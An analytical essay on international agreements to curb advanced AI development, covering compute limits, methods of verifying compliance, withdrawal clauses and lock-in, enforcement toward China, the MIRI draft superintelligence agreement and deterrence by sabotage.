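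*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft that Scher co-wrote, would ban any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. It would also require owners to declare any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. At realistic speeds, 16 H100s would need two years to reach the banned level, so a small undeclared cluster is of limited use for cheating.

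Naval tonnage was also only a rough measure of fighting power, but it went out of date more slowly than computation does as a measure of AI ability. The draft cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, 10²⁴ operations in five years would achieve what takes 243 times as many today. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods, which is much harder to inspect than a data center.

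### What is ready and what is not

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two questions: whether declared chips are doing what their owner claims, and whether the owner has undeclared chips or undeclared uses for them. It describes six layers of methods, each of which could in principle answer both questions. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

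The table combines these layers with the simpler inspections that Scher and Thiergart propose. The times are their estimates from November 2024.

| Method | What it could show | What it exposes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering and counting chips | How many chips a declared site holds | The site's location and size | Under a year |
| Monitored fences and gates | Whether chips leave the site | Deliveries and visitors | Under two years |
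| Slow connections between groups of chips | That the site cannot join a large training run | Very little, and no code | Mostly existing equipment |
| Power sensors, with samples of work run again | That declared work accounts for the chips' time | Code and models, inside a secure facility | Needs research |
| Devices that intercept data between chips | Whether the chips ran the declared work | Potentially all the data exchanged | Strongest versions need new hardware |
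| Secure features on chips | What each chip computes | Detailed activity, ideally encrypted | At least two years |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Hidden sites and false declarations | Whatever staff know | Available now, with uncertain results |

Physical access can substitute for missing technology. For example, inspectors could let groups of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside world. This would hinder training across groups, which requires chips to constantly exchange large amounts of data, while still letting the chips answer users' questions in text, which requires sending much less. Inspectors would use cameras to confirm that nobody had changed the wiring. But the limit might also block harmless work with images or video, and a new training method might get around it.

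The more ambitious tools have been slow to develop. In late 2025, the draft superintelligence agreement reported no known significant progress on secure chips and estimated that a robust version would take another two to five years. Baker and colleagues also expect the technical layers to remain open to evasion until researchers solve several hard problems. An agreement signed soon would therefore depend on inspection visits, cameras and people.

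The more people know about a secret project, the more likely it is that one of them will report it. If each member had a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, a project of 300 people would have a 95 percent chance of exposure that year, but a project of 30 would have only a 26 percent chance. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. A cheating government would choose fewer and more loyal people, and it will need fewer still as AI takes over more of the research. A Chinese engineer who talked to foreign inspectors would run a far greater risk than an American one, so relying on insiders would probably catch American violations more easily than Chinese ones.

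The largest gap in inspection is finding hidden sites. The drafters think intelligence agencies can probably locate a data centre with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect great difficulty with fewer than 100. Developers are also learning to train one model across many small sites. Scher and Thiergart would therefore track chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings, but millions of chips were already in circulation before anyone kept a register of them.

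R Street's objection is therefore too strong for large training runs, which inspectors could make difficult to hide. It is more accurate for small-scale work, research done on paper, and dangerous uses of existing models. Baker and colleagues themselves doubt that verification could hold back a given level of AI ability forever, though it could give governments time to prepare defences.

### When inspection reveals too much

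Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because of a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspection has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it helps a rival defeat that state. If the rival needs more inspection than the state can safely allow, no agreement is possible, even if both want one. They find this trade-off in Iraq after 1991, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

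Suppose a state would gain 40 by cheating and lose 100 if caught. Inspection deters cheating if the chance of detection is above 40 percent. Suppose the agreement is worth 10 to an honest state, and inspection exposes secrets worth 0.3 for each percentage point of detection. The honest state will accept a detection rate of at most 33 percent, which is too low to deter cheating. If a better inspection method exposed half as much, the state would accept up to 67 percent, and any rate between 40 and 67 percent would work. Doubling the penalty would also help, because it would lower the detection rate needed to 20 percent.

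States have reason to fear that inspections will expose their secrets. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN inspection mission in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand a "challenge inspection" at short notice anywhere in another member's territory. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies for AI policy, credits these inspections with a crucial role in the treaty's success. Yet no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years. Members may have been reluctant to risk being inspected in return, though the threat of inspection alone may have deterred some cheating.

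For data centres, the trade-off is mild when inspectors only count chips, but severe when they check what the chips are doing. A count reveals roughly how much computing power a country has, which other states can already estimate from satellite images and sales records. Checking the chips' use may require access to a model's code and weights, the trained numbers that make it work. Scher and Thiergart think governments could come to guard these as closely as the location of nuclear weapons.

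Baker and colleagues propose that a computer inspect the model instead of a person. The owner would send its encrypted model and data to a computer that both sides had examined, and the computer would report only whether the model had passed an agreed test. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic. But current chips might not protect the model and data from a determined government, and each side would have to trust that the other had not tampered with the computer.

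The other danger is that declared sites become targets. Baker and colleagues point out that Washington and Moscow told each other where their nuclear bases were, and that a state can deter attacks or harden its buildings. This is more reassuring for a nuclear power than for a country like the United Arab Emirates, where Iranian drones have already hit data centres. The draft agreement would increase the risk by moving small clusters into fewer, larger sites. Its drafters see an advantage in such sites being easier to disable if a country broke the rules, but a government that doubted its rivals' assurances would see this as a reason to hide some of its chips.

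### Why inspection does not stop a state from leaving

The United States withdrew openly from the Iran nuclear deal and the ABM Treaty, so inspectors had nothing to detect. To make open withdrawal harder, negotiators have to rely on *institutional lock-in*, the laws, bodies and procedures that make a commitment slow or difficult to reverse.

The United States can make an international commitment in three main forms. A *treaty* needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting. The president can make an *executive agreement* without that vote, sometimes under a law passed by ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress. A *political pledge* has no legal force. The Constitution sets out how to enter a treaty but not how to leave one, and presidents have ended treaties on their own. When President Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, Senator Barry Goldwater sued him. The Supreme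 Court dismissed the case in 1979 without deciding who had the power to end a treaty.

| Commitment | Form in US law | Notice required | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Treaty | Six months | President Bush left without a vote in Congress, and a court dismissed a suit by 32 representatives |
| Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed surveillance flights | Treaty | Six months | The United States left in November 2020 |
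| Paris climate agreement | Executive agreement | None allowed for three years, then one year | The first exit took over three years and the second took one |
| World Health Organization (WHO) | Membership authorised by Congress | One year | A new president cancelled the notice given in 2020, but the notice given in 2025 took effect |
| Iran nuclear deal | Political pledge | None | President Trump announced the exit and ended American participation on the same day |

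In these cases, the waiting period mattered more than the legal form. Trump announced in June 2017 that he would leave the Paris agreement, but its rules kept the United States in until 4 November 2020, the day after he lost an election. The country rejoined under Joe Biden within four months. Trump's first attempt to leave the WHO also failed, because the one-year notice period ran past the end of his term. The notice period did not stop his second attempt, because he gave notice at the start of a term.

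A clause that barred states from giving notice of withdrawal for four years, and then required a year's wait, would guarantee at least one US presidential election between signature and exit. A government could still undermine the agreement before leaving. The Trump administration dismantled climate rules while the United States was still in the Paris agreement, which let each country set its own targets. An AI agreement would need inspections and limits that stayed in force until the notice period ended.

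A notice period can also give states time to negotiate. North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice, and suspended its withdrawal one day before it took effect. The negotiations that followed produced the Agreed Framework. When North Korea left in 2003, it claimed that it had only one day of notice left to give. A better clause would require a state that suspends its withdrawal to give the full notice again before leaving.

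Making an agreement a treaty probably has some value in itself. Julian Nyarko, a legal scholar who compared three decades of American agreements, found that treaties lasted longer than executive agreements. Part of the reason may be that presidents send the Senate the deals that already have broad support. That support would be the useful evidence for a rival state, because sixty-seven Senate votes for an AI treaty would show that both Democrats and Republicans wanted it, even though a later president could still withdraw without the Senate's approval.

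### Laws, bodies and small steps

Congress has tried to use legislation to make it harder for presidents to leave treaties. In 2019 it required the administration to give it 120 days' notice before starting to leave the Open Skies Treaty. The administration ignored the requirement, and the Justice Department argued that it interfered with the president's constitutional powers. In 2023 Congress barred any president from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or a new law. It is unsettled whether this would stop a determined president.

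A law that bans the dangerous activity itself may be sturdier than one that bans leaving the treaty. After joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States made it a crime for anyone in the country to produce or possess such weapons. If a president left the convention, that law would stay in force until Congress repealed it. A similar law on large training runs would bind companies directly and give their lawyers and staff a reason to object. But a president could decline to enforce it, and because the United States has never left the convention, how much such a law would help is untested. Laws can also make leaving easier. Congress required the president to certify every 90 days that Iran was complying with the nuclear deal, which gave Trump a regular occasion to attack the deal.

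Standing international bodies have a mixed record. UN nuclear inspectors kept working in Iran after the United States left the nuclear deal, because their agency did not depend on American participation in it. Iran stayed within the deal's main limits for another year. But the United States disabled the World Trade Organization's appeals court without leaving the organisation, by blocking new appointments until, in December 2019, too few judges remained to hear a case. A body in which any member can veto staff or budgets therefore offers little protection against a member that wants it to stop working.

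The other approach is to make an exit less damaging. In a *phased exchange*, each side delivers a small part of what it promised and waits for the other to do the same. Suppose a government would gain 100 by taking all of its rival's concessions and withholding its own, while continued cooperation is worth 30. If both sides exchange everything at once, a government that cheats gains 100 and loses 30. If they exchange in ten equal steps, cheating at any one step gains only 10, so both governments do better to continue as long as later cooperation remains worth more than 10.

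Under an interim agreement that took effect in January 2014, Iran stopped its most sensitive enrichment and received $4.2 billion of its own frozen money in instalments over six months. Either side could have stopped after any payment. Although the agreement was only a political pledge, the two sides renewed it until the full deal replaced it two years later. Inspectors could confirm each step on enrichment, which helped the two sides avoid the kind of dispute that undid the June 2026 memorandum.

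AI concessions may be hard to divide into equal steps. A country might lose little by giving up the first tenth of its chips, but be unable to recover after giving up the last tenth of its lead. Each step would have to shift the balance of power only slightly, and negotiators can only estimate the size of the shift.

### What could bind China

Most of these American devices have no close Chinese counterpart. The standing committee of China's legislature ratifies important treaties, but no independent court or opposition party can make the leadership honour them. In 2018 the legislature voted 2,958 to 2 to remove the limit on presidential terms. China promised in a 1984 treaty with Britain that Hong Kong's way of life would remain unchanged for 50 years. In 2017 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the treaty a historical document that no longer had practical significance. Britain disagrees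 and accuses China of breaking it.

Chinese policy can still be steady without legal barriers. China has repeated its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first since 1964, under every leader from Mao Zedong to Xi. No war has tested the pledge, and China has so far given up little to keep it, so it is better evidence of consistent policy than of willingness to make a sacrifice. Alliance records also suggest that authoritarian governments are more likely to break commitments after a succession, and the pledge would be a poor guide to what happens then.

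An American negotiator should therefore put little weight on ratification in Beijing and more on arrangements that a Chinese leader could not undo quietly, such as resident foreign inspectors and chips held abroad. Expelling the inspectors would give immediate warning. A long notice period would also give warning, though nobody could be sure that China would observe it. Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask for the same protections, given how easily American presidents have left treaties.

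### A draft agreement as a test

The most detailed proposal for combining these devices is the draft superintelligence agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt its development. Within 120 days, members would have to move every cluster above the 16-chip limit into declared facilities. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. The United States and China would form the executive council, which other states could join later.

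The council is the draft's weakest point because it acts only when all its members agree. A challenge inspection needs the council's consent, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote within 12 hours to stop it. To compensate, the draft lets both powers use their own intelligence services, but satellites cannot replace inspections inside buildings.

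The veto also affects the training limit. The head of the technical body could tighten the limit at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. If better methods kept emerging despite the research ban, one government could let the limit grow looser in practice by vetoing any change. Lowering the limit automatically each year, unless both powers voted otherwise, would avoid this.

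A member that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. The drafters acknowledge that this goes beyond the withdrawal clauses they found in earlier treaties. The rule would be excellent if it could be enforced against a superpower, but a government that had decided to race would be unlikely to give up its chips. It might instead skip the notice and either cheat in secret or walk out. Harsh exit terms can therefore discourage the orderly departures that give other members time to respond, and they could also keep countries from joining.

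If a member suspects a violation, the accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council can then call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks to bombing. Any member may also take Protective Actions on credible evidence that someone, inside or outside the agreement, is developing superintelligence. The attacking member must limit itself to stopping the work, publish its conditions for ending the attack, and not seek territory or a change of government.

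Those limits are in effect assurances against what Libya and Iran had reason to fear. Yet the attacker would judge for itself whether the evidence was good enough. The council would review the attack afterwards, but the United States or China could veto any finding against itself. A smaller country that had handed over its chips would have no veto, and no vote on amendments, which need only the council's consent.

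The drafters also propose reaching the agreement in stages. The United States and China would begin by promising not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids. They would then exchange annual reports on their most powerful systems and announce large training runs in advance, and later test inspection methods together. These are sensible small steps, but most of the sacrifice comes at the end, when the training ban and the 120-day deadline take effect. The drafters consider consolidating the largest sites first and smaller ones later, but warn that this would leave more time to hide chips. Powell's argument for gradual shifts in power supports the slower approach. Counting and sealing chips quickly, then moving or restricting them slowly, might meet both concerns.

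### Enforcement by threat

Some strategists would rely on threats without any treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang describe what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. As Fujimoto and Benz summarise it, rivals would preventively sabotage any state's bid for dominance through AI. Each government would hold back because it expected an attempt to fail.

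Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states sabotage rivals' AI projects that threaten them, is attractive because it does not depend on anyone keeping a promise. A state sabotages a rival's project out of fear and needs no court or council to order it. The name recalls nuclear deterrence, but the comparison is loose. A nuclear power retaliates after an attack that everyone can see, whereas here a government would have to strike before the danger arrived, relying on intelligence about a secret programme. That is closer to the preventive attacks in Debs and Monteiro's model, where poor information leads states to attack rivals that were not arming.

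Deterrence of this kind needs assurances as much as a treaty does. A state gains nothing by stopping short of the forbidden line if its rivals will sabotage it anyway, and it may not know where the line is. Pauly's dilemma applies here because the better a state becomes at disabling a rival's data centres, the harder it is to believe its promise to leave compliant ones alone. Governments would have to define the forbidden projects and give an innocent state some way to prove it was not running one, and these steps would make up much of a verification agreement.

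Sabotage may also fail to end a programme. A government can copy a trained model to another site in advance, and may shut inspectors out of the damaged sites after an attack, as Iran did. A threat to attack might still be useful as a last resort for enforcing an agreement that includes inspections, since an attack would then follow evidence that others could examine.

### The case against lock-in

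Making an agreement hard to leave also makes it hard to correct. Fujimoto and Benz note that AI may advance considerably while diplomats are still negotiating. Limits on training computation could become irrelevant if developers found ways to get dangerous abilities from existing models by running them longer. The limits could also block harmless work once safety methods improved. In the draft agreement, lifting them would require both the United States and China to agree, and whichever country was behind would have a reason to keep them.

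McBride and Thierer think binding limits would hold back the United States while authoritarian rivals ignored them. American law, journalists and company lawyers would probably make secret cheating harder in the United States than in China. But presidents have also left agreements openly, and neither Congress nor the courts have stopped them, which weakens the argument. The concern is strongest for an agreement without effective inspection, where the United States might keep to a limit for years without knowing that China had broken it.

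Even supporters of an agreement have reason to want a way out. If inspectors found a large secret programme, a member bound by the limits for another year could lose the race before it was free to respond. An AI agreement could include escalator clauses, modelled on those in the 1936 naval treaty, that suspend specific limits as soon as inspectors confirm a serious breach but leave inspections and communication in place.

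Negotiators could also make the procedures harder to change than the technical limits. Rules on inspections, chip registers and notice periods would be slow to amend, while the limits would expire or adjust on a fixed schedule. This would leave room for mistakes about the technology, but an unwilling government could let the limits lapse at each renewal date without announcing that it was leaving the agreement.
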